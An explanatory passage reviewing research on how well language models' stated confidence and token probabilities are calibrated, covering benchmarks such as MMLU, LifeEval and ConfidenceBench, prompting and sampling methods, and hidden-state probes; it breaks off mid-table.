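Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured the damage on MMLU, a test with four-option questions from 57 subjects. They took six open models and ran each in three forms: the base model, the post-trained model with the same plain prompt, and the post-trained model in chat format, the layout that marks which text comes from the user and which from the assistant. They read confidence from the probabilities of the answer letters. Three of the six show the range:

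| ECE on MMLU | Base | Post-trained, plain prompt | Post-trained, chat format | Accuracy, base → chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 | 74% → 79% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 | 68% → 73% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 | 49% → 58% |

On average across all six, post-training added 13.1 percentage points to the ECE and the chat format added another 2.7, raising it from about 0.06 to 0.22. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues attribute the chat format's effect to a bias toward the model's own answers. Accuracy rose by nearly five points over the same two steps, even though calibration worsened.

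In each of the three families, the larger model was better calibrated after post-training. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) describes the same general pattern in earlier research. Part of the advantage comes from the larger models' higher accuracy, because a model that gets 83% of questions right can be overconfident by at most 17 points, while one that gets 58% right can be overconfident by up to 42. Accuracy doesn't explain all the differences in calibration, however. Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.1 70B were within five points of each other in accuracy, but Gemma's ECE was more than twice as high (0.245 against 0.109).

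Base models' good calibration also applies mainly to their token probabilities. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked for a percentage on each of the four options in turn, the base models' average ECE was 0.39, and the post-trained models in chat format reached 0.61. This test is severe because three of the four options are always wrong, so a model that tends to agree with whatever answer it reads will do very badly. Under easier conditions, stated confidence can be better calibrated than token probabilities, as Tian and colleagues found for post-trained models in 2023.

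Token probabilities have a further weakness in models that reason before they answer. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* that once the reasoning contains a line such as "therefore the answer should be C", the token "C" becomes very likely whether or not the reasoning was sound. Its probability then mostly measures whether the model will repeat the answer it has already stated.

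### Why training might favor overconfidence

Developers commonly post-train a language model on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, a separate reward model learns to predict which answer they would choose, and further training pushes the language model toward answers with high predicted scores. Steyvers and Peters suggest that this process may pass on people's preference against answers that express uncertainty. Reward models may also add their own bias. Leng and colleagues (2025), as summarized by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, found that reward models often favor confident answers whether or not they are correct. With such a reward model, removing a hedge raises an answer's score even when the hedge was warranted.

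Xiao and colleagues (2025) propose a different mechanism, preference collapse, in which training toward the preferred answer takes probability away from the alternatives, some of which may be correct. Suppose a base model splits its probability 60/30/10 over three answers, and its first choice is right 60% of the time. If preference training moves the split to 95/4/1 without teaching the model anything new, the model will pick the same answers as before and still be right 60% of the time, but it will be overconfident by 35 percentage points. This mechanism would explain damage to the token probabilities more directly than a preference for confident wording does.

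A third explanation concerns how tests are graded. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai and colleagues argue that training and testing reward guessing over admitting ignorance. Many tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 20% chance of being right then expects 0.2 points from a guess and zero from abstaining, so it should always guess. If a wrong answer instead costs c points, guessing pays only when

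$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

which comes to 50% for a penalty of one point and 75% for a penalty of three. This argument accounts well for models that answer when they should abstain. It says less about inflated percentages, since a model could guess and still attach "20%" to the guess.

The before-and-after comparison is consistent with all of these explanations but can't distinguish between them, because post-training combines several steps. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on models' self-assessment, adds two more explanations, training data in which failure and uncertainty rarely appear and the length of the task.

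### A test with known probabilities

Most calibration tests can only estimate the true chance of success from the share of answers that were right, which takes many answers. Michael and colleagues designed a test, LifeEval, that gets around this. Each question gives a person's sex and an age that the person has already reached. The model guesses the age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Official US life tables list the chance of dying at each age, so the researchers can calculate the correct probability for any guess:

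$$p(k, r \mid a, s) = \sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r} S_i(a,s)\, q_i(s)$$

Here k is the guessed age at death, r the permitted error, a the age already reached and s the sex. S<sub>i</sub> is the chance that someone who has reached age a will live to age i, and q<sub>i</sub> is the chance that someone who reaches age i will die at that age. The sum adds up the chances of death at every age the guess covers. The researchers define a question's difficulty as one minus the probability that the best possible guess is correct. For example, guessing to within 20 years is easy for a man who is already 80, while guessing to within one year is very hard for someone whose age is unknown.

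They gave 808 such questions to 11 models, of which these five show the spread:

| | True probability of its guesses | Stated confidence | ECE | Rise in overconfidence with difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 54.4% | 57.2% | 0.031 | 0.05 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 53.4% | 0.025 | 0.09 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 54.0% | 49.8% | 0.063 | 0.33 |
| GPT-4o | 54.5% | 59.8% | 0.085 | 0.60 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | 53.0% | 79.8% | 0.267 | 1.00 |

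The guesses were almost equally accurate, and close to the best achievable average of 56.8%, so differences in accuracy can't explain the differences in ECE, although they might on MMLU.

The last column is the slope of a line relating overconfidence to difficulty. A slope of zero means confidence falls exactly as fast as the chance of success, and a slope of one means confidence does not change with difficulty, as with Claude Haiku 3. Because the guesses were near the optimum, subtracting the slope from one gives roughly the sensitivity measure that Lichtenstein and Fischhoff used on people. The result is about 0.40 for GPT-4o, close to their untrained volunteers (0.37), and 0.67 for Claude Sonnet 4, close to their experts (0.60). However, the comparison favors the models, because LifeEval questions include the permitted error, whereas trivia questions don't indicate how hard they are.

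Reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, were much better calibrated than ordinary chat models. Their average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the chat models, and the correlation between their stated confidence and the true probability was 0.94, compared with 0.48. They also rounded less, as 61% of their figures were multiples of five, compared with 91% for the chat models.

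Some of this may be skill at statistics. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have seen the life tables in training, and a model that has learned roughly how lifespans are distributed can work out the answer without assessing its own knowledge. On other tasks, reasoning can even hurt. Liu and colleagues report that Sha and colleagues found that long chains of reasoning raised performance but made it harder for models to distinguish their right answers from wrong ones.

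### ConfidenceBench

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 200 multiple-choice questions that they have kept private, so that the answers cannot leak into training data. There are 50 questions of each of four types. Spatial questions describe objects being moved about, such as a marble in an upturned mug with a hole in it. Mathematics questions need several precise steps. Word-lookup questions ask for a particular word in a well-known book. The "unknowable" questions depend on having been in a certain place, for example to see the color of a kiosk on a Madrid street corner on a given day. Each model answered every question three times, with a probability from 0 to 100. One human volunteer also took the test, with internet access and one minute per question.

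The fourth column below, which is not from the study, gives the Brier score each model would have received if it had stated its own overall accuracy as its confidence every time. This score is the uncertainty term in Murphy's decomposition.

| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score with flat confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
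| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

ffrench-Constant and colleagues rank the models by Brier score and call Claude Opus 4.6 the best calibrated. Its tie with Gemini 3.1 Pro hides a difference. Gemini reached 0.103 largely by getting more questions right, and its confidence figures improved on a flat guess by only 0.040. Those of Opus 4.6 improved on it by 0.079. The volunteer gained most of all, 0.103, and also had the lowest ECE, though one person's single attempt is a thin basis for comparing humans with machines.

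The study also reports that five models did worse than a "calibrated-random baseline" of 0.1875, the expected score for guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence. Even a perfectly calibrated model can do worse than this baseline. A model that gets 60% of answers right and always states 60% is perfectly calibrated and far more useful than a random guesser, but it gets a worse score of 0.24 because outcomes near fifty-fifty are harder to predict than outcomes that are usually wrong. Compared with the score each model would get by always stating its own average accuracy, two of the five (Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) do better, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 are about level or slightly behind, and only Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite is clearly worse.

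Almost all of Flash-Lite's confidence figures were either near 25% or between 80% and 100%, with little relation to whether the answer was right. Flash-Lite is newer than Gemini 2.5 Pro, so a later release date doesn't guarantee better calibration. More computation at the time of answering doesn't guarantee it either. GPT-5's score improved from 0.141 to 0.117 when the researchers raised its reasoning effort from low to standard, but it was 0.121 at high effort. The difference between the last two scores is well within the variation between runs.

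Poor calibration becomes a bigger problem when a model acts on its beliefs. In Joshi (2026), *Confident at the moment of action*, Flash-Lite played a chess variant in which players can secretly transfer royal status from the king to another piece, and win by capturing the enemy's royal piece. Each turn, the model chose a move and gave probabilities for where the enemy's royal piece was. It captured a piece that it had rated at least 50% likely to be royal 62 times. It was right once, whereas a calibrated player would have been right about 31 times or more. These captures accounted for nearly all of its miscalibration at capture time. Four other model set-ups showed the same tendency more weakly, but each made only 8 to 24 such captures. Flash-Lite could still win games despite its mistaken beliefs, so its win-loss record would not have revealed the problem.

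### What is known about the newest models

Published tests of stated confidence lag behind the models people are using. The newest models in ConfidenceBench are Claude Opus 4.6 and the Gemini 3.1 series, and LifeEval covers models from the generation of OpenAI's o3 and Claude Sonnet 4. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) tested five models on 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi that resolved after the models' training data ended, so no model could have memorized the answers. All five were overconfident, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The comparison of base and post-trained models covers only open models of 4 to 70 billion parameters, because outsiders need access to both versions to compare them.

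*A Calibration Benchmark for LLM Beliefs Across a Taxonomic Hierarchy*, a small test on the EA Forum, covers slightly newer models. Models gave low, middle and high estimates of the size of bird genera, families and orders, and Claude Sonnet 5 was better calibrated than Sonnet 4.6. The test is too small to settle much, but it shows how expected calibration error (ECE) can mislead. GPT-4o had the best ECE because its confidence hardly varied and happened to match its accuracy.

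Developers' reports on newer models address factual errors, but with different measures. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra made substantially fewer factual errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on conversations in which users had flagged a mistake by an earlier model. This result measures accuracy and doesn't show how confident Astra was in its remaining errors.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, comes closer. It uses a set of factual questions on which a right answer earns a point, a wrong one loses a point and an abstention counts as zero. Mythos 5.1 had a net score of 0.57. That score alone could mean 57% right and the rest abstentions, or 78.5% right and 21.5% wrong. Mythos 5.1 abstained less than the earlier Mythos 5 and gave both more right and more wrong answers.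 Its net score was slightly lower but within the margin of error, so the added right and wrong answers must have nearly canceled out. Answering raises the expected score only above 50% confidence, so the new model seems to have taken on more questions at about that break-even point. However, a decision to answer or abstain shows only whether the model's confidence was above or below a threshold.

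### Too bold on some questions, too cautious on others

Across the six sets of questions that Michael and colleagues used, the models' average confidence was 88% and their accuracy 79%. It would be tempting to subtract nine points from everything. LifeEval shows what would happen:

| Permitted error in LifeEval | Stated confidence | True probability | After subtracting 9 points |
|---|---|---|---|
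| 1 year (hardest) | 34.2% | 9.6% | 25.2% |
| 20 years (easiest) | 80.5% | 92.0% | 71.5% |

The discount reduces the error by just over a third on the hardest questions but nearly doubles it on the easiest, where the model was already too cautious. This is the hard-easy effect found in people, and Michael and colleagues explain it the same way.

A curve would do better here than a flat discount, because the low figures need lowering and the high ones raising. But a curve assumes that a given figure means the same thing wherever it appears, and the other question sets suggest otherwise. Nearly all the models were underconfident on science trivia and on reading passages from a US college entrance exam. They tended to be overconfident on logic puzzles from the law school admission test and when judging whether a supplied answer was false. A stated 90% is therefore probably too low on a science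 question and too high on a logic puzzle. (The logic result rests on only 86 of the original 230 puzzles, because the researchers kept only those that every model had answered in a usable form.)

Calibration also varies between models. Liu and colleagues report that smaller models tend to be overconfident on every kind of task, and larger ones mainly on difficult tasks. In ConfidenceBench, Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question, so any reduction in its stated confidence would have made its calibration worse. Flash-Lite was severely overconfident on spatial and word-lookup questions but slightly underconfident on unknowable ones. Several strong models also gave 25% confidence on unknowable questions, which would be correct for pure guessing, but they were right far more often than that. Perhaps the wrong options were less plausible than the question writer intended.

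Even a correction fitted to one model might not carry over from one test to another. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest ECE of 11 models on LifeEval (0.025) but the second highest of 15 on ConfidenceBench (0.198).

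## Changing how a model is asked for its confidence

An operator who doesn't know which of a model's past answers were right can't fit a discount or a curve to its confidence, but can still change how they ask for it. They can ask the model about its answer in a different way, or collect several answers and see whether they agree.

### Asking for a number

In 2023, most assistants did not provide their token probabilities. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) estimated them by asking each question ten times and taking the share of replies that gave the most common answer. They then asked for a guess and the probability that the guess was correct. On 1,000 trivia questions, ChatGPT's ECE was 0.140 with the first method and 0.068 with the second. On science questions the two were close, at 0.256 and 0.234. Asking for four guesses with a probability for each, and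 keeping the most likely one, lowered the ECE to 0.054 on trivia and 0.065 on science, but made the reply slightly longer.

The stated numbers were hardly better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Tian and colleagues measured this by tracking how accuracy rises as a system answers only the questions it is most confident about. Even with four guesses, ChatGPT's score rose only from 0.869 to 0.896 on trivia and from 0.752 to 0.763 on science. Not every model benefited, since Claude 1 was worse calibrated on science when it stated a number.

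Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) found in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* that the confidence levels models stated mostly fell between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five. Across eight test sets, GPT-4's stated confidence had an average ECE of 0.180 and an AUROC of 0.627. GPT-3.5 did worse, at 0.377 and 0.551. When GPT-4 worked step by step through school mathematics problems, it stated 100% confidence in every answer and got 93.6% of them right. Its ECE was low, at 0.064, but its stated confidence could not distinguish right answers from wrong ones because it was the same for all of them.

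The same pattern persists in newer models. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) asked Google's open model Gemma 4 31B to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 on a difficult multiple-choice test, and more than 98% of the ratings were 100.

Xiong and colleagues also tried more elaborate prompts. In one, the model had to split a problem into steps, give a confidence for each and multiply them, so five steps at 95% each would give an overall confidence of 77%. Multiplying lowers the overall confidence for any long solution, whether or not the solution is sound. The prompts often reduced ECE, but AUROC stayed low and no prompt was best in every case.

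### Showing the model its answer as the user's

People often find mistakes more easily in someone else's work than in their own. With this in mind, Xiong and colleagues had a model answer a question in one chat, then asked it in a new chat how likely that "possible answer" was to be correct. This prompt helped GPT-4 more consistently than the others they tested.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested the idea directly on MMLU, using the six post-trained models whose calibration they had compared with that of the base versions. Each prompt contained a question, four options and one of the options as the answer. The two versions presented that answer differently:

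| Part of the prompt | Answer shown as the model's own | Answer shown as the user's |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | "Answer the following multiple-choice question" | "The following is a multiple-choice question (with answer)" |
| Place of the answer | In the assistant's reply | In the user's message, under the options |
| Request | "how confident are you that your answer is correct?" | "how confident are you that the answer is correct?" |

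This request asked for a percentage. A second form asked for one of seven phrases from "very low" to "very high", which the researchers spaced evenly from 0 to 1. A third asked whether the answer was correct and took the probability of the token "true" as the confidence. The averages over the six models were:

| Way of asking | ECE, own → user's | Fall in ECE | Fall in mean confidence | Brier score, own → user's |
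|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "true" | 0.288 → 0.190 | 0.098 | 0.158 | 0.297 → 0.208 |
| Percentage | 0.608 → 0.429 | 0.179 | 0.181 | 0.547 → 0.352 |
| Phrase | 0.501 → 0.240 | 0.261 | 0.268 | 0.433 → 0.181 |

The models were less confident in the same answer when it appeared to come from the user. They would have been more confident if the tendency to flatter the user had been the stronger influence. GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern, with ECE gaps of 0.077, 0.087 and 0.113. The method requires one more request, in which the model rereads the question and answer.

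It is harder to tell how much of the gain comes from better judgment. The models judged all four options in turn, so only a quarter of the answers they judged were right, and almost anything that lowers confidence will improve the scores. For percentages and phrases, ECE fell by nearly the same amount as confidence, as it would if confidence had simply shifted downward. Saying 25% every time would give a Brier score of 0.1875, better than the improved scores for two of the three ways of asking. But with phrases, the two Qwen3 models reached Brier scores of 0.060 and 0.064, which required telling many right options from wrong ones.

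The improvement seen with four options also appeared when the models judged single answers with no options listed, with average ECE gaps between 0.063 and 0.181 on three other test sets. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues report no AUROC for any of these tests. Their two prompts differ in wording as well as in where the answer appears. One uses "your answer" and the other uses "the answer", which may explain some of the effect.

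### Asking before the model answers

Another way to separate judging from answering is to ask for the judgment first. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, showed a model ten science questions at a time and asked how many it could answer correctly. A separate request then collected the answers. As a control, they also had the models answer ten questions and estimate their score in the same reply. These are the average ECEs over nine sets of high-school, college and expert questions:

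| | Answer and confidence together | Answer ten, then estimate | Estimate ten without answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.232 | 0.179 | 0.132 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.332 | 0.387 | 0.138 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.270 | 0.247 | 0.145 |

The paper reports a 58% reduction for GPT-4o, but the correct figure is 43%, because the column of averages in its results swaps GPT-4o and Claude. About half of GPT-4o's gain came from estimating ten questions at once. For the other two models, nearly all of the gain came from leaving out the answers.

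The method made calibration worse on easy questions. Llama got 90% of the college biology questions right with or without it, but its ECE rose from 0.014 to 0.171. The method can also lower confidence too much on hard questions. On a set of obscure facts, GPT-4o's average confidence dropped from 87% to 25%, while it answered 36% correctly. GPT-4o's estimates did follow difficulty more closely than before, but Claude's and Llama's mostly just became lower across all questions and still varied little with difficulty.

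The estimate takes one short request per ten questions, and an operator can get it before requesting any answers. But "seven out of ten" doesn't show which three will be wrong, so this version of the method has no AUROC for individual answers.

### Asking about every candidate answer

A model that evaluates only its own answer may not account for how plausible the alternatives are. In *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt*, Wang, Ma and Liu (2025) asked models to reason, list the possible answers and assign them probabilities that add up to 1. For questions without fixed options, the list also had to include "None of the above". The answer given the highest probability counted as the model's answer.

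Scaling a model's probabilities for the possible answers so they total 100% can reveal doubt that a single figure doesn't show. Suppose a model gives its first choice 90% on two questions, but gives the runner-up 10% on one and 60% on the other. Dividing by the totals leaves the first choice at 90% on the first question but cuts it to 60% on the second. This changes how the answers rank by confidence as well as the level of confidence, so it can improve discrimination.

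| | ECE, one confidence → all candidates | AUROC, one confidence → all candidates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, multiple choice | 0.263 → 0.136 | 0.648 → 0.760 |
| GPT-4.1, free answers | 0.277 → 0.100 | 0.679 → 0.718 |
| DeepSeek-V3, multiple choice | 0.241 → 0.143 | 0.689 → 0.733 |
| DeepSeek-V3, free answers | 0.285 → 0.094 | 0.712 → 0.731 |
| Qwen3-4B, multiple choice | 0.425 → 0.202 | 0.658 → 0.670 |
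| Qwen3-4B, free answers | 0.630 → 0.331 | 0.645 → 0.681 |

Accuracy hardly changed. The gains in AUROC are evidence of better discrimination, though they are smaller than the gains in ECE. The AUROC gains may also be slightly inflated if Wang and colleagues used the formula they print, which gives no credit for ties and so favors methods that produce more varied confidence scores.

Much of the effect came from requiring the model's confidences to add up to 1. Without that requirement, GPT-4.1 had an ECE of 0.223 and an AUROC of 0.680 on multiple-choice questions. Dividing each confidence by their total afterwards, with no further reasoning, improved ECE to 0.109 and AUROC to 0.750. On free-answer questions, the same division lowered AUROC from 0.733 to 0.674, perhaps because the model had left plausible answers off its list.

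On one set of medical exam questions, where GPT-4.1 was already right 94% of the time, asking it to list candidate answers worsened its calibration (ECE rose from 0.053 to 0.073) but made its confidence much better at separating right answers from wrong ones (AUROC rose from 0.679 to 0.812). An operator who looked only at calibration would have rejected the prompt and missed this improvement.

The method failed on olympiad mathematics, where a chain of calculation leads to one result and plausible alternative answers are hard to list. Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell from 73% to 67% and its AUROC from 0.741 to 0.653, while its ECE rose from 0.239 to 0.305. Listing candidate answers takes a single request but makes the reply longer.

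### Reasoning for longer

The evidence that longer reasoning improves a model's confidence is mixed. Reasoning models did well on the life-expectancy test. In tests by Wang and colleagues, the version of Qwen3-4B trained for long reasoning was slightly more accurate than the ordinary version on a broad multiple-choice test. Its ECE was better (0.207 against 0.243), but its AUROC was worse (0.685 against 0.764). The two versions were trained differently, so longer reasoning may not be the only cause of these differences.

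Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, varied how much one model reasoned. They took statements from UN climate panel reports, removed the confidence label scientists had given each one ("low", "medium", "high" or "very high") and asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to guess it. Larger reasoning budgets made the guesses more overconfident, and accuracy stopped improving beyond a modest budget. This test measures how well a model judges the evidence for a claim, which is related to but different from judging its own answers.

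*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) gives an example of how this can happen. The open model gpt-oss-20b began with "maybe in 2005" and, after more reasoning, wrote that it was "fairly sure", though it had found no new evidence. The model sometimes invented details that supported its first guess, then continued reasoning from text that included them.

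*Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (2025) found the opposite on tasks with several solutions, where longer chains of reasoning were associated with lower confidence and less overconfidence. *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (2026) found no consistent effect of length.

The findings conflict partly because some compare different questions while others track changes within a single question. Models write more on hard questions, so long reasoning tends to accompany low confidence even if the reasoning itself raises confidence. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) found both patterns in models that answer questions about images. Longer chains went with lower confidence, but within each chain the probability of the final answer rose, at almost the same rate for wrong answers as for right ones. An equal rise for both doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong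 ones, and it makes the model more confident in its mistakes.

### Asking several times

In repeated sampling, the operator asks the same question several times, with some randomness in how the model picks its tokens. The share of replies that agree is used as the confidence, instead of anything the model reports about itself. Zhang and colleagues used the same share as a target for retraining, but repeated sampling alone doesn't change the model's weights.

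"1912", "in 1912" and "the year 1912" should count as one answer, so the replies first have to be grouped by meaning. Tian and colleagues used a language model to decide which replies were equivalent. A related measure, semantic entropy, comes from work by Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar in 2023 and uses the sizes of all the groups:

$$H = -\sum_g s_g \log s_g$$

where s<sub>g</sub> is the share of replies in group g. If all replies agree, the entropy is zero. Ten replies that split 7/2/1 have an entropy of 0.80, and a 7/1/1/1 split has 0.94, although the leading answer has a 70% share in both. Entropy can rank answers from most to least certain, but it is not a probability, so it has no calibration until someone converts it into one.

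Xiong and colleagues compared two measures of GPT-3.5's confidence, agreement among five replies and a single stated confidence, letting the model reason step by step in both cases. Averaged over five test sets, using agreement lowered ECE from 0.250 to 0.187 and raised AUROC from 0.564 to 0.730. The largest gain was on school mathematics, where AUROC rose from 0.548 to 0.927. A calculation can go wrong in many ways, so wrong answers tend to differ from each other while correct ones match. On professional law, AUROC reached only 0.656.

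Agreement can also be combined with the model's stated confidence. With GPT-4, one such method, which used the order in which the model ranked its guesses, had an ECE of 0.069, compared with 0.120 for agreement alone. Average AUROC stayed at about 0.67, so the combination improved calibration but did not better separate correct answers from incorrect ones.

Agreement measures consistency, and a model can be consistently wrong. Suppose a model has learned the error that Sydney is the capital of Australia. If it answers "Sydney" to all ten requests, the agreement is 100% and the entropy is zero, just as they would be if the answer were correct. Had it learned the error less firmly, it might have answered "Sydney" six times and "Canberra" four times, and the 60% share would have been a warning. Sampling is therefore better at catching guesses and slips than settled misconceptions. The results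 of Tian and colleagues fit this. The ECE of GPT-4's agreement score was 0.445 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, compared with 0.078 on trivia.

The other drawback is that five replies take about five times as much computation as one. Listing candidates can reduce the number of replies needed. On one broad test, Wang and colleagues combined the two methods and matched the best Brier score of the strongest competing method with about a sixth of the computation.

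### How much depends on the wording

A prompt can change a model's stated confidence for reasons unrelated to its answer. Xu and colleagues found that models gave higher confidence when told to play an expert and lower confidence when told to play a layman, though their accuracy hardly changed. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) compared requests for a "probability", a "confidence" or a "certainty" on several scales, and found that larger models' figures were more stable across wordings. A model's figures can also vary when the same request is repeated. In *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories* (2026), a Claude model's repeated ratings of one answer typically varied by about 2 percentage points on a broad academic test, but by about 13 on a very hard science test.

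Whether stated confidence or token probability appears to work better can also depend on how researchers measure token probability. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang tested five small open models on four question sets, for 20 combinations. They kept each answer and its stated confidence fixed and changed only the text that came before the answer when they read its token probability. The average token score was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. The token scores' average AUROC rose from 0.568 to 0.757, from clearly below that of stated confidence (0.702) to above it. Judged by ECE, the better method changed in 8 of the 20 combinations. The early finding that stated confidence beats a model's underlying probabilities may therefore not hold when those probabilities are measured differently.

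Kim and Kang also gave the models answers to rate, without indicating who had written them. Writing a correct answer in its standard form instead of an accepted alternative raised confidence by an average of 0.114. Replacing another model's plausible wrong answer with the correct one raised it by only 0.056, so the form of the answer had about twice the effect of its correctness. The models gave the correct answer higher confidence than the wrong one in 32% of pairs, equal confidence in 46% and lower confidence in 22%. With ties counted as half a win, that is a score of 0.55, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

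When a model had answered wrongly, it also gave its own answer 0.044 more confidence than another model's wrong answer. Nothing in the prompt marked the answer as its own, so Kim and Kang suggest that the model may favor the answer it would give anyway. Presenting an answer as the user's would not remove such a bias.

### Better judgment or a lower scale

Listing candidate answers and sampling repeatedly both improve discrimination on many tasks, as measured by AUROC, which doesn't change when all confidence scores shift by the same amount. Both methods add information about rival answers that a single confidence figure leaves out. Published results for the ownership prompt and for asking in advance mainly show lower confidence rather than better discrimination.

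Kumaran suggests that stated confidence partly measures how ready a model is to stand by its answer, so it might change without any gain in knowledge. Four models answered questions and rated their confidence, and later saw each answer again and chose either to give it to a user or to reply "I don't know". Ratings on a scale of labelled levels predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.53 to 0.65, but their AUROC for the later choice was 0.05 to 0.26 higher. Token probabilities predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80 and usually predicted the choice about equally well. This account would fit the ownership result, since crediting the answer to the user may weaken the model's readiness to stand by it without supplying evidence about whether it is right.

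A prompt that only lowers all of a model's confidence figures has the same risk as a flat discount, and the figures alone don't show where it will make calibration worse. An operator can use any of these methods without a record of outcomes, but needs at least a sample of questions with known answers to choose between them, preferably questions like those the system will face in use.

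## Reading confidence from a model's internal activity

Someone who runs a model on their own machines can record the numbers it computes while producing an answer. Those numbers may contain signs of a likely mistake that don't appear in the text. *Language Models Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2025) reports that a simple classifier using these numbers detected errors better than existing methods. Kumaran suggests that a model's stated confidence partly measures its readiness to stand by its answer. If so, the internal numbers could be a better guide to whether the answer is right.

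### How a probe works

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer outputs a list of several thousand numbers, which researchers call a hidden state. A probe is a small classifier that turns a hidden state into a probability that the model's answer is correct. Building and using one takes four steps:

1. Collect questions with known answers, have the model answer them, and mark each answer right or wrong.
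2. For each question, save the hidden state at a fixed point, such as the last token of the question or the last token before the answer.
3. Fit a formula that predicts the marks from the hidden states.
4. For a new question, save the hidden state at the same point and put it into the formula.

The formula is usually logistic regression:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Here h is the hidden state, w holds one coefficient for each number in h, and b is a constant. A probe for the open model Olmo-3-7B has 4,097 parameters, while the model itself has seven billion weights, which don't change. Fitting normally uses the same logarithmic penalty as the first stage of language-model training, so the probe tends to be calibrated on questions like those it was fitted to.

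More complicated classifiers don't seem to help. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compared several designs on five open models, with 600 labeled examples per subject. Linear formulas were the best calibrated, while small neural networks fitted the training examples too closely and did worse on new ones.

### Probes compared with stated confidence

*On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared probes with stated confidence on seven sets of questions. Each model answered every test question 100 times, and the share of correct answers was the target. Without first answering the question, the model had to say how likely it was to get it right. The probe used the hidden states at the end of the question. The Brier scores below measure the squared distance between each estimate and that share, so a perfect estimate would score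 zero.

| Brier score, stated confidence → probe | Olmo-3-7B | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.272 → 0.110 | 0.246 → 0.116 | 0.120 → 0.103 |
| Obscure facts | 0.274 → 0.013 | 0.467 → 0.031 | 0.189 → 0.026 |
| School mathematics | 0.044 → 0.036 | 0.046 → 0.038 | 0.025 → 0.029 |
| Competition mathematics | 0.063 → 0.037 | 0.098 → 0.047 | 0.019 → 0.022 |
| Harder competition mathematics | 0.213 → 0.109 | 0.409 → 0.058 | 0.058 → 0.097 |
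| General exams | 0.156 → 0.100 | 0.126 → 0.099 | 0.080 → 0.088 |
| Graduate-level science | 0.267 → 0.107 | 0.272 → 0.157 | 0.107 → 0.146 |

The probe outperformed stated confidence on every set for Olmo and Qwen, but gpt-oss-20b's stated confidence did better than the probe on five of seven. This may be because gpt-oss-20b is a reasoning model and can start working on the question before it states its confidence, while the probe uses only the hidden states from before any reasoning.

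The largest gains, on obscure facts, are less impressive than they look because Olmo answered only 2% of those questions correctly. A probe could score well by giving a confidence of about 2% every time. On trivia, the probe also ranked the questions better than Olmo's stated confidence did. Its rank correlation with the share of correct answers was 0.64, compared with 0.34 for stated confidence.

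The probe had another advantage, since it had learned from questions with known answers. When Yang and colleagues used the same questions to fit a correction curve to the stated confidence, the probe still won on all seven sets for Olmo and on five for Qwen, but on none for gpt-oss-20b. (Showing the models a few worked examples instead made no consistent difference.)

Once fitted, a probe adds almost no computation, because the model has to process the question anyway. Most of the computation goes into labeling the training questions. Yang and colleagues first used 100 attempts per training question, but 10 gave probes that were about as good.

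Probes do better on reasoning models if they use a hidden state from after the reasoning. Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, took the last token before the answer. They fitted a probe on 10,000 trivia questions and applied it without changes to three other sets of factual questions. The results for Qwen3-14B were:

| | Accuracy | ECE, stated confidence → probe |
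|---|---|---|
| Trivia (same kind as in training) | 73% | 0.178 → 0.015 |
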